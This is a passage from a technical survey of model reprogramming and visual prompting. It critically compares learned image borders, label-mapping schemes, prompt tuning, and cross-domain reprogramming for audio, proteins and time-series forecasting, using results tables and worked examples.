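trainable values. The 2018 frame surrounded a small picture, but this border lies on top of the picture itself and alters 46% of its pixels. Bahng and colleagues put no limit on the border's strength, since they had no reason to hide it.

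"Exploring Visual Prompts for Adapting Large-Scale Models" also tests square patches in fixed and random places. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, the border did best, which the paper suggests is because the object of interest tends to be near the centre of an image. Changing a single pixel raised accuracy on EuroSAT by 3 points.

CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a vector and one that does the same for text. Its developers trained it on 400 million pairs of images and captions so that matching pairs get similar vectors. To classify a picture, a user writes a sentence for each class, such as "This is a photo of a dog", and CLIP chooses the sentence whose vector is most similar to the picture's. Bahng and colleagues kept one fixed sentence per class and trained only the border. These are some of the accuracies:

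| Dataset | CLIP with text only | Text and learned border | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 5.1% | 88.4% | 65.4% | 95.7% |
| Counting objects (CLEVR) | 20.2% | 81.4% | 66.0% | 94.4% |
| Satellite images (EuroSAT) | 40.0% | 96.4% | 95.3% | 97.9% |
| Flowers | 61.9% | 70.3% | 96.9% | 97.4% |
| Pets | 85.9% | 85.0% | 89.2% | 88.5% |
| Average of 12 datasets | 54.2% | 78.2% | 83.1% | 86.9% |

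The average overstates how much the border helps on most tasks. The first three datasets in the table and a second set of aerial images account for 84% of the total gain. On the other eight datasets, the border adds 5.6 points on average. It beats the linear probe only on the first three, and trails it by 11 points on the remaining nine.

The baseline was also weak. Random guessing would get about 10% of the house numbers right, so CLIP's 5.1% is a poor measure of what it can recognise. On the satellite images, Bahng and colleagues found that the border helped more when the sentences were worse. Some of the 24-point average gain therefore makes up for poor wording, and better sentences might have done the same.

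The gains were generally larger for datasets that look unlike ImageNet and for datasets whose images resemble one another. Both patterns make sense because the prompt is a single fixed border, which can correct a shift shared by all the images but can't adapt to each one.

### Why CLIP does better than ordinary classifiers

The same border did much worse on three ordinary vision models. With it, they averaged 26% to 33% accuracy over the twelve datasets, 39 to 47 points below linear probes on the same models, which reached about 72%. For CLIP, the gap was 5 points.

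Bahng and colleagues think the output mapping may explain this. With CLIP, the possible answers are the new task's own class names. For the other models, they followed the 2018 attack and assigned old labels to the new classes arbitrarily, so the border might have to make the network classify every picture of a buttercup as a shark.

They checked this on a small set of cat and dog pictures with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. When a dog breed stood for "dog" and a cat breed for "cat", accuracy was 100%. When they swapped the two labels, it fell to 62.5%. An unnatural mapping can therefore greatly reduce accuracy even with two classes, but this test can't establish that the mapping explains the whole gap, because CLIP also differs from the other models in its training data and architecture. If the mapping were the main cause, a better one should bring ordinary classifiers close to their linear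 probes, and later work makes it possible to check whether it does.

### Pictures from new places

A model that will work in a new hospital or with a new camera has to cope with images unlike its training data. Bahng and colleagues tested this with CLIP on three datasets in which the test images come from different places than the training images:

| Task | Text only | Text and learned border | Linear probe | Fine-tuning |
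|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours in tissue from new hospitals | 52.7% | 89.8% | 84.9% | 83.3% |
| Satellite images of new regions and years | 13.5% | 32.9% | 36.3% | 46.6% |
| Wildlife photographs from new cameras | 14.1% | 51.7% | 66.7% | 54.9% |
| Average | 26.8% | 58.1% | 62.6% | 61.6% |

On average, the border was 3.5 points behind fine-tuning, compared with 8.7 on the twelve earlier datasets. Bahng and colleagues infer that prompting is robust because the frozen weights can't adapt to accidental features of the training images. The evidence for this is weak, because the two gaps come from different tasks and a linear probe also leaves the weights frozen. The win on tumours also didn't hold for every model. The border beat the probe by 9.7 points with one of the ordinary vision models, but lost by 5.7 with each of the other two.

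### Matching old labels to new ones

*Understanding and Improving Visual Prompting* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2022) compared three ways to assign a classifier's old labels to new classes. One is random mapping, the 2018 convention. Another is frequency mapping, which uses the model's most common predictions before training, as Tsai and colleagues did, but assigns only one old label to each new class.

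The weakness of frequency mapping is that the learned pattern changes the model's predictions, so a label that fitted best before training may no longer fit afterwards. Chen and colleagues therefore repeat the count throughout training. Iterative label mapping alternates between two steps:

1. With the current pattern in place, count the model's predictions and reassign the labels.
2. With those labels fixed, improve the pattern by gradient descent.

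The labels change a lot at first and then settle, often on an old label for something that looks similar. "Marigold" settled on "orange", and "spear thistle" on "cardoon", another plant with purple flower heads. On a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet, repeating the count raised accuracy from 20.0% to 27.9% on flowers and from 18.1% to 24.8% on the 100-class CIFAR-100.

Switching from random to frequency mapping can matter even more. On 37 breeds of cat and dog, it raised accuracy from 9.3% to 62.9%. ImageNet includes many of these breeds, so the classifier could already recognise the animals, but the random mapping made no use of that ability.

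All three methods still allow only one old label per class. *Bayesian-guided Label Mapping for Visual Reprogramming* (Cai, Ye and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of the problem in which the best old label for the CIFAR-10 class "automobile" is "moving van", but that label is already assigned to "truck".

Suppose a classifier has only three labels, and someone runs 100 pictures of automobiles and 100 of trucks through it. These invented counts show how often it predicts each label:

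| Predicted old label | Automobile | Truck | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving van | 50 | 75 | 125 |
| Sports car | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Tow truck | 5 | 20 | 25 |

Frequency mapping starts with the largest count and assigns "moving van" to trucks. Since that label is no longer available, automobiles are assigned "sports car", the label with their second-highest count, and "tow truck" is not used.

Bayesian label mapping keeps all the counts. It first estimates how likely each new class is, given the old label, by dividing each count by its row total. A prediction of "tow truck", for instance, means a truck with probability 20/25 = 0.8. It then divides each column by its sum, which is 1.5 for both classes here, so that the weights for each class add up to 1:

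| Old label | Probability of automobile | Probability of truck | Weight for automobile | Weight for truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving van | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.27 | 0.40 |
| Sports car | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Tow truck | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.13 | 0.53 |

(In the full method, Cai and colleagues also add 1 to every row total so that a label the model never predicts doesn't cause a division by zero.)

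Now suppose a new picture of a truck gets raw scores of 2.5 for "moving van", 3.0 for "sports car" and 4.5 for "tow truck". One-to-one mapping compares 3.0 for automobile with 2.5 for truck and gets the answer wrong. With the weights, the scores are

automobile: 2.5 × 0.27 + 3.0 × 0.60 + 4.5 × 0.13 ≈ 3.1

truck: 2.5 × 0.40 + 3.0 × 0.07 + 4.5 × 0.53 ≈ 3.6

and the answer is right. The weights come from counting, so they need no gradients. As in iterative mapping, the method recalculates them as the learned pattern changes. With weights from the first pass alone, accuracy drops by about 10 points on both traffic signs and house numbers, which look very different from ImageNet photographs.

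An extended version adds up the model's probabilities for its top few labels instead of counting only the first. With a learned frame around each image and ResNet-18 as the frozen model, Cai and colleagues report these averages over twelve datasets:

| Output mapping | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 27.2% |
| Frequency, counted once | 37.2% |
| Iterative | 40.6% |
| Bayesian | 45.3% |
| Bayesian, with several top labels | 46.7% |
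| Trained linear layer | 56.3% |

A better gradient-free mapping thus improves on the random one by 19.5 points. The gain is largest where there are many classes. On house numbers, which have only ten classes, iterative mapping remains slightly better. This fits the theory of Ye, Chen and Liu, in which a restrictive output mapping causes errors that more data cannot remove.

But the mapping explains only part of the gap to the linear probe. On the same twelve datasets and network, Chen and colleagues' linear probes average 67.9% accuracy with no learned input. The learned frame is more than 11 points behind even with a trained output layer. That layer receives only the network's 1,000 label scores, while a probe uses the richer features from which those scores are computed. The frame also leaves less room for the picture.

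Chen and colleagues also reused the brain scans on which Tsai and colleagues had reported a wide lead over fine-tuning. With ResNet-18, iterative mapping reached 76.9% and fine-tuning 60.6%. With ResNet-50, iterative mapping reached 63.5% and fine-tuning 70.2%, and with a larger network the figures were 67.3% and 73.1%. Prompting thus beat fine-tuning only on the smallest of the three networks, although Chen and colleagues consider it uniquely suited to this small dataset.

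CLIP needs no mapping between image labels, but someone still has to choose the sentences that describe its classes. Chen and colleagues treated each combination of a class name with one of 81 sentence templates as an old label and used the iterative method to choose among them. With a learned border, accuracy rose from 70.0% to 83.7% on flowers, where "a close-up photo of a buttercup" worked better than the standard sentence. It rose by 7.1 points on textures and 4.6 on human actions, but by no more than 1.3 on the other eight datasets.

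*Attribute-based Visual Reprogramming for Vision-Language Models* (2025) replaces the template sentences with descriptive attributes of each class. A buttercup, for example, might have "glossy yellow petals". The border can then use visual details that CLIP already associates with those words, and the paper reports better results than with class names alone.

### Fitting the pattern to each image

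A fixed border can help the classifier on one image and hurt it on another. *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting* (2024) shows this with images of three cats. The classifier was most confident about the Sphynx when the added pattern was medium-sized, about the Abyssinian when it covered the whole image, and about the Bengal when it was narrow. When all images shared one mask, training raised the loss on some of them. The proposed method instead uses a small convolutional network to produce a mask for each image, which sets how strongly the shared pattern acts on each pixel and colour channel.

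*AdaViPro* (Yang, Tian and colleagues, 2024) measured how much choosing the position of the learned pattern improves accuracy. A small network switches the pattern on or off in each square region of the image. It uses a map of the image's edges, so it can learn to leave the object uncovered. With CLIP and the usual width of 30 pixels, average accuracy on nine datasets rose from 76.0% to 78.2%. A linear probe reached 86.0%, so choosing the position closed about a fifth of the gap.

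The difference is much larger for wide borders, which tend to hide the object. On textures, the fixed border scored 57.1% at a width of 30 pixels but 38.4% at 112, where it covers the whole image. Switching regions on and off raised the score at that width to 63.4%. Without the edge map, accuracy on this dataset at the usual width fell to 51.5%, below that of the fixed border.

Both methods are more complex than using a single pattern for every input, because a network has to process each image before the frozen model does. The more capable that network is, the more of the new task it could do by itself. Yang and colleagues keep their network small, with about 130,000 extra trainable values.

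### Learned tokens inside a vision transformer

Someone with access to a model's internals can prompt it without changing the pixels of the input image. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches, turns each patch into a vector, and processes the vectors much as a language model processes tokens. Jia, Tang and colleagues could therefore adopt prompt tuning almost unchanged in *Visual Prompt Tuning* (2022), and they name work on language models as their inspiration.

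The shallow version of Visual Prompt Tuning inserts learned vectors among the patch vectors at the first layer. The deep version inserts new learned vectors at every layer, replacing those from the layer before. For a model with 12 layers, 86 million weights and vectors of 768 numbers, inserting 50 learned vectors at a time adds 38,400 values in the shallow version and 460,800 in the deep one. Both versions also train a linear classifier on the model's output, so they need no label mapping.

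Jia and colleagues tested visual prompts on 24 tasks, including structured tasks, such as counting objects or judging distance, and specialised tasks, which use medical and satellite images.

| What is trained | Fine-grained (5 tasks) | Natural (7) | Specialised (4) | Structured (8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All weights | 88.5% | 75.9% | 83.4% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe | 79.3% | 68.9% | 77.2% | 26.8% |
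| Shallow vectors and linear classifier | 84.6% | 76.8% | 79.7% | 47.0% |
| Deep vectors and linear classifier | 89.1% | 78.5% | 82.4% | 55.0% |

The linear probe has the same kind of classifier on top, so the difference of 28 points on structured tasks must come from the learned vectors. The deep version also beat full fine-tuning on 20 of the 24 tasks, a better result than prompt tuning had achieved with language models.

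That win may depend on the experimental setup. Nineteen of the tasks have only 1,000 training images each, which favours methods that change little of the model, and Jia and colleagues tuned their settings separately for each task. They did find that the deep version kept its lead on the fine-grained tasks as the training sets grew. But in *Visual Prompting Reimagined*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) used a larger vision transformer, full training sets and ten vectors per layer throughout, and found that fine-tuning beat visual prompt tuning by 2.7 to 5.1 points in each of three groups of tasks.

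Like prompt tuning for language models, visual prompts reduce storage more than they reduce training computation. Xiao and colleagues point out that training also requires keeping the frozen model's intermediate results in memory, because the gradient passes back through all its layers.

The long path that gradients take back through the model may also make training unstable. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Visual Prompt-Agnostic Evolution*, found that vectors in early layers soon stop changing, while those in late layers swing back and forth. They think this happens because gradients are weak in the early layers and each layer learns its vectors independently. Their remedy starts the vectors from image frequencies that the frozen model already uses to tell the new classes apart, and penalises vectors that a single shared matrix cannot predict from the previous layer's vectors. This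 raised the original method's average on the 19 small tasks by 2.9 points and made training 1.8 times as fast. Newer variants, which started from higher averages, gained 0.9 to 2.8 points.

### What the pixels contribute

Zhang and colleagues used access to the inside of a model to test whether pixels are a good place for a prompt at all. Their activation prompt adds a learned array δ to the activations z of one chosen layer l:

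z⁽ˡ⁾ + δ⁽ˡ⁾

At l = 0, z is the image itself and the method is an ordinary pixel prompt, so they could compare the same operation at different depths. They used 29 datasets altogether. These are the averages for the 19 with full training sets:

| What is trained | ResNet-101 | Vision transformer (ViT-L/16) |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 75.76% | 85.20% |
| Pixel prompt and linear classifier | 76.03% | 87.54% |
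| Activation prompt and linear classifier | 80.45% | 89.17% |
| All weights | 91.69% | 92.34% |

Every prompt in this study is used with a trained linear classifier, which Zhang and colleagues mention only in an appendix. The results in the second row therefore reflect both the prompt and the classifier. On ResNet-101, adding the pixel prompt raises average accuracy across the 19 datasets by 0.27 points over the classifier alone. This gain comes entirely from the house numbers dataset, where accuracy rises from 66.3% to 80.7%. On the other 18 datasets, the prompt lowers accuracy by half a point on average. A prompt of zeros would give exactly the same results as the classifier alone, so the losses must come from training that overfits or settles on a poor pattern.

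The pixel prompt helps more on the vision transformer, where it adds 2.3 points. The activation prompt adds 4.0 points on the vision transformer and 4.7 on ResNet-101. It also beats the pixel prompt on all seven datasets that Zhang and colleagues tried with CLIP, by 0.9 to 6.9 points.

Pixel prompts also took a lot of memory to train. On ResNet-101, training one took 12.2 GB, more than the 10.3 GB for fine-tuning the whole network, because training has to backpropagate the gradient to the image. The activation prompt, which sits near the end of that network, needed 6.3 GB.

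Prompts work better in a late layer of a convolutional network and in an early layer of a vision transformer. Zhang and colleagues argue that a prompt works best where the model combines information from the whole image, which convolutional networks do in late layers and vision transformers do in early ones. For a simplified transformer with two layers, they prove that a prompt in the first layer needs a number of training examples proportional to the number of patches P, while their bound for the second layer grows as P² log P.

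Zhang and colleagues conclude that pixel prompts have intrinsic limits. Their experiments support this well for the models they tested, where the pixel prompt was less accurate and less efficient on average. Their theorem supports it less strongly, because it compares two inner layers of an idealised model and doesn't cover pixels. The activation prompt is no substitute for fine-tuning, since it remains 11 points behind on ResNet-101. On small networks, it also fails to beat simply retraining only the normalisation layers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the activation prompt mostly directs what a model has already learned, much as Petrov and colleagues found for prefixes in language models.

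### When only the input can change

These results give someone who has the model little reason to learn a pixel pattern. A linear probe is usually more accurate and takes less compute to train, and methods that work inside the model do better still. Pixel prompts make more sense for someone who can submit images to a system but can't alter it. Bahng and colleagues used gradients to train their border, but once it is trained, a user only needs to add it to each picture.

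Text recognition is a practical example, because many organisations use a finished system that they can't retrain. In *Whispering to a Blackbox*, Samandarov, Ismoiljonov and colleagues (2026) trained a network to adjust images before they reach EasyOCR, without changing EasyOCR's weights. They used 300,000 artificial images of text with blur, noise and compression. They measured the character error rate, which is roughly the number of wrong, missing or extra characters divided by the length of the correct text.

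Their network is a diffusion model, which turns noise or a damaged picture into a clean one in several steps. It first learns what clean text looks like and then how to undo damage. The researchers run it on 5,000 images with five random seeds each and pass the result of every step to EasyOCR. They keep about 1,000 results that happened to improve recognition and train the network to reproduce them. Finally, they refine the network with reinforcement learning, using EasyOCR's accuracy and confidence as the reward. No pixel may change by more than 0.1, so a person should hardly notice the change.

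This reduced the error rate from 0.77 to about 0.69. The best of 16 hand-made filters, which evens out local contrast, reached 0.71, and reinforcement learning without the earlier stages reached 0.72. The improvement over the filter is small, and text with an error rate of 0.69 is still largely unreadable. The filters' limit is only the best result among those tested, although Samandarov and colleagues call it a "theoretical inevitability". The experiment shows that a system's own errors can guide changes to its input without access to its weights. It isn't reprogramming in the full sense, because EasyOCR still does the task it was built for and the change differs from image to image.

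Someone who controls the object in front of the camera can also change the input before the image is taken. In *Unadversarial Examples*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) designed patterns that make an object easier for a model to recognise. They chose patterns that lower the loss on the correct label, whereas an attacker would choose patterns that raise it. They tested the patterns on standard image benchmarks, in simulated robotics and with real objects. According to *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021), such patches on a landing pad made a drone's landings much more reliable.

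Bahng and colleagues imagine a pedestrian who wears a pattern that makes them more visible to cars, without access to the cars' software. They distinguish their own visual prompt, a border that is the same for every class, from an unadversarial pattern, which belongs to one class of object and improves a task the model already does. A patch on a landing pad can push the model towards "landing pad", so it is closer to a universal perturbation put to good use than to reprogramming.

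## Reprogramming speech and language models for other kinds of data

Tsai and colleagues gave tables of correlations computed from brain scans to an ImageNet classifier, which had been trained on photographs. Using a frozen model on a kind of data it was not trained on is called cross-domain reprogramming. Researchers have since tried it with speech recognisers on sensor readings, English language models on proteins, and image classifiers on DNA.

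Reprogramming is attractive because recorded speech and English text are plentiful, while labelled heartbeat and protein data are scarce. It is less obvious why the method should work. Ye and colleagues define reprogramming as fitting a new task into the features a model has already learned, but good accuracy doesn't prove that this happens. The layers trained around the frozen model may be able to do the task alone, which can be tested by removing the frozen model. Or the frozen model may supply only some nonlinear function that an untrained network could also supply, which can be tested by giving the frozen model random weights.

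### A heartbeat inside a learned sound

A voice recording is a single sequence of numbers over time, like a heartbeat trace or the output of an engine sensor. *Voice2Series* (Yang, Tsai and Chen, 2021) used this similarity to turn a model that recognises spoken commands into a classifier of such time series.

The main frozen network is small, with about 200,000 weights. It was trained on about 106,000 one-second recordings to distinguish 35 spoken words, such as "yes", "no", "up" and "down", and it classifies 96.9% of test recordings correctly. Each recording has 16,000 values. A heartbeat trace in ECG 200, one of the new datasets, has only 96, so as a sound at the same sampling rate it would last 0.006 seconds.

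The method pads the trace x with zeros to the full length and adds a learned sound:

x′ = Pad(x) + M ⊙ θ

Here θ is a list of 16,000 values, the only ones that training changes, and the mask M keeps the learned sound from overlapping the trace, as in the 2018 attack. The method can also place up to ten copies of the trace at equal intervals. A fixed layer then converts the result into a spectrogram, which shows how strong each pitch is at each moment, and the frozen network assigns probabilities to the 35 words. Each of the two diagnoses is assigned 17 of the words at random, and its score is the average probability of those words.

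According to *Voice2Series-Reprogramming*, the documentation of the released code, the training script omits the mask, so the learned sound also covers the trace. The documentation reports that this makes little difference.

The frozen network must do the classifying, because the trained part supplies the same sound with every trace and the words are assigned to classes at random. The network may not need to have learned speech, however, since Englert and Lazić reprogrammed networks with random weights to recognize digits.

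### How good the results were

Yang and colleagues tested Voice2Series on 30 datasets from the UCR archive, a standard collection of time-series tasks. It beat the best published result on 13, tied on 6 and lost on 11. In their abstract, they combine the wins and ties as 19 out of 30; in the conference version, they had counted 22 out of 31. The comparison is demanding because, on each dataset, Voice2Series is compared with the best of many methods. On the three heartbeat datasets, it lost by 0.7 to 3.9 points.

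Its average accuracy was 89.4%, against 88.0% for the best published results. Nearly all of that lead comes from three of the 30 datasets, which cover worm movements, lightning signals and finger-bone outlines. Yang and colleagues report a p-value of 0.0017 for the overall difference, but an ordinary paired t-test on their published accuracies gives about 0.13, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

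Some individual figures are also doubtful. Voice2Series scored exactly 100% on FordA and FordB, two sets of engine recordings. *Rethinking Attention Mechanism in Time Series Classification* (2022) reports about 94% on FordA for the better classifiers and 82 to 84% on FordB for several. A user of the released code got 93% on FordA, according to an open issue listed in Ecosyste.ms' *huckiyang/voice2series-reprogramming issues and pull requests*. The sample runs in the code's documentation also end at about 93%, though after 20 passes through the data instead of the paper's 100. Yang and colleagues tried up to 50 combinations of settings per dataset and reported the best, but did not make clear whether the test data influenced that choice.

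The comparison with fine-tuning is not very informative, because the recipe used to train the fine-tuned network seems to have failed. The network averaged 57.6%, but it scored 9.5% on a task with seven classes and 34% on one with two, both below chance.

It is unclear how much the network's knowledge of speech matters. Yang and colleagues ran no test with untrained weights, but they did train the same network on other collections of sound. The version trained on speech commands averaged 89.4%, one trained on environmental sounds 84.5%, and one trained on two million clips from YouTube videos 80.7%. So the original training affects the results, and more data doesn't necessarily improve them. Yang and colleagues suggest that speech commands worked best because the clips are short, like the new time series. If so, the advantage would come more from the similar format than from knowledge of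 speech.

### A bound that leaves out the labels

Yang and colleagues also offered a theorem on why reprogramming works. It measures error as the straight-line distance between the model's list of probabilities and the correct list, which has a 1 for the right label and 0 elsewhere. The theorem states that

error on the new task ≤ ε + 2√K · W

where ε is the frozen model's error on its original task and K is its number of labels. W is the Wasserstein-1 distance between two clouds of points, the model's raw scores for its original data and its raw scores for the reprogrammed data. This distance is the least average distance that the points of one cloud must move to turn it into the other. If one cloud has points at 0 and 2 and the other at 1 and 3, every point moves by 1, and the distance is 1.

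The assumptions are that each new label is matched to its own old label, that the loss stays the same once the labels are translated, that θ is the best possible choice, and that the old and new examples are drawn independently. The experiments don't meet the first assumption because they average over many words for each class.

With 35 words, 2√K is about 11.8. Yang and colleagues approximated W with a related distance that averaged 1.83, so the bound is roughly 22. Two lists of probabilities are at most √2 (about 1.41) apart, so the bound would hold for any classifier, including one that is always wrong.

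A more basic fault of the theorem is that the distance W compares the two clouds as wholes, regardless of which points belong to which diagnosis. Suppose a frozen model recognises "yes" and "no" perfectly, and both are equally common. Whatever sound surrounds the traces, it answers "yes" to half of the healthy heartbeats and half of the diseased ones, and "no" to the rest, with the same scores as for speech. The two clouds are identical, so W is zero, and ε is also zero. The theorem then implies that the classifier makes no errors, but it is right only half the time.

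A lemma in the proof fails for a similar reason. It bounds the average difference between the model's answers to two independently drawn inputs by the distance between the distributions they come from. When both inputs come from the same distribution, that distance is zero, but the model still usually gives different answers to two random words.

As a measurement, the distance does better than the theorem. It fell along with the loss during training, and it put seven frozen models in exactly the order of their accuracy:

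| Frozen model | Weights | Distance | Average accuracy on new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention network | 0.2 million | 1.83 | 89.4% |
| Attention network with U-Net | 0.3 million | 1.87 | 87.4% |
| ResNet | 1 million | 1.89 | 87.0% |
| Temporal convolution network | 1 million | 1.90 | 86.2% |
| VGGish | 62 million | 4.72 | 67.0% |
| VGGish, first trained on YouTube clips | 62 million | 4.96 | 62.8% |
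| OpenL3 | 4.7 million | 5.31 | 60.3% |

But the distance depends on the learned sound, so nobody can use it to choose a model before training the sound. The theory of Ye, Chen and Liu is more useful here because it is directly about whether examples with different answers end up under the same original label.

### Speech models for other languages and for music

Later work on audio often changed more than the input. *Low-Resource Music Genre Classification* (2022) keeps a pretrained audio model frozen but computes a different change to the input for each piece of music, instead of adding the same pattern to every piece. Chen reports that combining reprogramming with careful fine-tuning produced the improvement both in this work and in work by Yen and colleagues (2023) on spoken commands in languages with little data. The best results in those two cases therefore don't show what a learned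 input can do with a frozen model.

In *Efficient Black-Box Speaker Verification Model Adaptation with Reprogramming and Backend Learning*, Li and Lee (2023) adapted two speaker verification models, which decide whether two recordings come from the same person. The models had been trained mostly on English speech and were adapted to Chinese, so only the language changed. The method has two separate parts, a learned sound added to the recording and small layers trained on the model's output. The sound lasts 0.3 seconds, with half placed before the recording and half after it. Li and Lee also cite work that reprograms speech recognisers across languages.

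The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts strangers as often as it wrongly rejects the right person:

| What is trained | SE-ResNet34 | ECAPA-TDNN |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.5% | 17.8% |
| Output normalisation | 9.3% | 11.0% |
| Learned sound and output normalisation | 10.2% | 10.4% |
| Output layers with 32 units | 8.6% | 10.1% |
| Learned sound and output layers with 32 units | 8.0% | 9.3% |
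| All weights | 8.8% | 9.6% |

Combining the learned sound with trained output layers beats full fine-tuning on both models, but the output layers alone achieve 82% of the combination's improvement on the first model and 90% on the second. The learned sound is a useful supplement to the trained layers here, but a weak method without them. With only normalisation at the output, adding it made one model worse and the other slightly better.

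Li and Lee also found a way to train an input that needs fewer queries when the model's gradients are unavailable. They run a small second network beside the frozen one. Each training step uses the frozen model's output but sends the gradient back through the small network, which they discard after training. This takes one query per example, while the random perturbations used by Tsai and colleagues take many. With 32 units at the output, this version was hardly better than training the output layers alone (8.61% against 8.63% on SE-ResNet34), but with 64 units the improvement was larger (7.91% against 8.56%).

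### Proteins in the vocabulary of an English model

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which biologists write as a string over an alphabet of 20 letters. An English language model has no useful embeddings for these letters as amino acids, so a method for proteins has to create them. Vinod, Chen and Das tried this on molecules in 2020. Their 2025 paper, *Reprogramming pretrained language models for protein sequence representation learning*, describes the full method for proteins, called R2DL.

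R2DL builds each amino acid's embedding out of the embeddings of a few English tokens. Suppose that embeddings have two numbers, and that the tokens "river", "stone" and "light" have the embeddings (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The method might represent the amino acid alanine as 0.5 × "river" + 2 × "light", which is (2.5, 2), and leave "stone" out. For the whole alphabet at once, this is

V_T = Θ V_S

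where V_S has one row for each English token, V_T has one row for each amino acid, and each row of Θ holds the weights for one amino acid. The version of BERT with 110 million weights has about 30,000 tokens and embeddings of 768 numbers. V_S is then 30,000 × 768, V_T is 20 × 768, and Θ must be 20 × 30,000. Chen's survey instead multiplies V_S by a 768 × 768 matrix on the right. That product would have 30,000 rows, one for each English token, and couldn't equal V_T.

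Most entries of Θ are zero because an algorithm called k-SVD keeps only k English tokens for each amino acid. Vinod and colleagues choose k by trying several values. Gradient descent on the new task's loss then adjusts the weights in Θ while BERT stays frozen. BERT's original labels stand for the new task's labels, so a BERT trained to classify reviews by sentiment might output "positive" for toxic proteins and "negative" for harmless ones.

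R2DL does not require an amino acid to be represented by English words of related meaning, so the words contribute less meaning than they may seem to. If k were unlimited, combinations of 30,000 embeddings could produce practically any vector of 768 numbers, and R2DL would amount to learning 20 new embeddings from scratch, or 15,360 values. This would be close to a soft prompt, except that the learned vectors stand for the letters of the input. The limit on k restricts which vectors R2DL can produce.

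Each letter gets the same vector wherever it occurs, so the frozen network has to compute what the combination of letters means. Vinod and colleagues argue that training on English helps because words and protein domains, the larger building blocks of proteins, follow similar statistical patterns. But R2DL's inputs are single amino acids rather than domains. A better test of whether training on English matters would be to learn a separate set of 20 vectors for a BERT with random weights.

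They report gains over existing methods of up to 11% in predicting a protein's stability and up to 3% in predicting toxicity. Their largest claim is that R2DL is over 10,000 times as data-efficient as models pretrained on proteins. They define data efficiency as accuracy divided by the number of biological sequences used in all stages of training, which excludes the English text used to pretrain BERT. The figure therefore mainly reflects how much protein data the other models were trained on. By this measure, a model that guesses at random between two classes after training on 1,000 sequences is about 5,600 times as efficient as one that reaches 90% accuracy after training on ten million.

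Even matching a protein model would not clearly show that a method has learned much about proteins. In 370 experiments with protein language models, Li, Amini and colleagues found that pretraining helped on almost every task, compared with simple representations of the sequence, but that performance on most tasks did not keep improving with more pretraining. On those tasks, a method can therefore come close to a large protein model without much knowledge of proteins.

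*Reprogramming Pretrained Language Models for Antibody Sequence Infilling* (Melnyk et al., 2023) extended the approach from classifying proteins to generating parts of them. Its model, ReprogBert, fills in the region of an antibody that determines what it binds to and how strongly. Few antibodies have a known sequence and structure, and models trained on so few tend to propose sequences that are too similar, so ReprogBert is also meant to produce varied ones. The task needs a richer output mapping than classification does, because the model must choose an amino acid for every gap.

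### Sentences and DNA as pictures

In 2018, Neekhara and colleagues translated one text vocabulary into another. In *Cross-modal Adversarial Reprogramming* (2022), they used image classifiers to classify text and DNA. As Chen describes it, the method maps each token to a small image patch, so a sentence becomes an image made of patches. A frozen classifier then sorts this image into its original categories, which stand for the answers to the new task.

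How much the patches can learn by themselves depends on the size of the vocabulary. A patch of 16 × 16 colour pixels has 768 values, so giving each of the four DNA letters its own patch requires learning only 3,072 values. A vocabulary of 10,000 words requires 7.7 million, enough for each word's patch to encode a good deal about whether the word is favourable. For sentiment, the frozen network might then do little more than add up this evidence. Its contribution should be easier to establish with DNA, where single letters carry almost no information and the order matters.

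### Time-LLM

The most disputed case concerns forecasting. Jin, Wang and colleagues, with Pin-Yu Chen among the authors, published Time-LLM in 2024 as a way to reprogram a large language model to predict electricity use, traffic or weather. As Tan, Merrill and colleagues (2024), in *Are Language Models Actually Useful for Time Series Forecasting?*, describe it, the method works like this:

1. It cuts the recent past of the series into patches, short stretches of consecutive values.
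2. An attention layer turns each patch into a weighted mixture of vectors condensed from the language model's word embeddings. A patch might become 70% of one vector and 30% of another.
3. The frozen model, LLaMA with about 7 billion weights, receives these mixtures together with the embeddings of a description of the series' statistics.
4. A trained linear layer converts everything the model puts out into the forecast.

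The mixtures resemble R2DL's combinations of English tokens, but they depend on the patch. Unlike the learned sound in Voice2Series, the trained layers could do the task alone. A linear layer that receives the recent past can produce a forecast, and Tan and colleagues cite earlier work in which a very simple model of this kind outperformed the leading transformers of its time.

Tan and colleagues therefore removed the language model. In one version, they passed the patches straight to the final layer. In two others, they replaced the language model with a single attention layer or a single transformer block, which they trained with the rest. They made the same changes to two related methods, OneFitsAll and CALF, which fine-tune small parts of GPT-2. These are the mean squared errors for Time-LLM on the eight datasets from the original paper (lower is better). The four ETT datasets contain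 readings from electricity transformers.

| Dataset | Time-LLM, as published | Time-LLM, re-run | No language model | One attention layer | One transformer block |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ETTh1 | 0.408 | 0.417 | 0.405 | 0.422 | 0.429 |
| ETTh2 | 0.334 | 0.360 | 0.345 | 0.353 | 0.359 |
| ETTm1 | 0.329 | 0.356 | 0.350 | 0.356 | 0.359 |
| ETTm2 | 0.250 | 0.260 | 0.252 | 0.259 | 0.253 |
| Illness | 1.435 | 2.017 | 1.956 | 1.789 | 1.795 |
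| Weather | 0.225 | 0.243 | 0.243 | 0.224 | 0.226 |
| Traffic | 0.387 | 0.421 | 0.428 | 0.416 | 0.416 |
| Electricity | 0.158 | 0.164 | 0.171 | 0.167 | 0.161 |

Across 13 datasets and two error measures, at least one of the three simpler versions beat the re-run Time-LLM in all 26 comparisons, CALF in 22 and OneFitsAll in 19. Looking at one version throughout is fairer, because having three gives the simpler side three chances in each comparison. The version with a single transformer block beat Time-LLM in 19 comparisons and tied in two. The version with the language model simply removed beat Time-LLM in 16 and tied in one.

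The cost differs enormously. On the weather data, Time-LLM took 3,003 minutes to train and the simpler versions about two.

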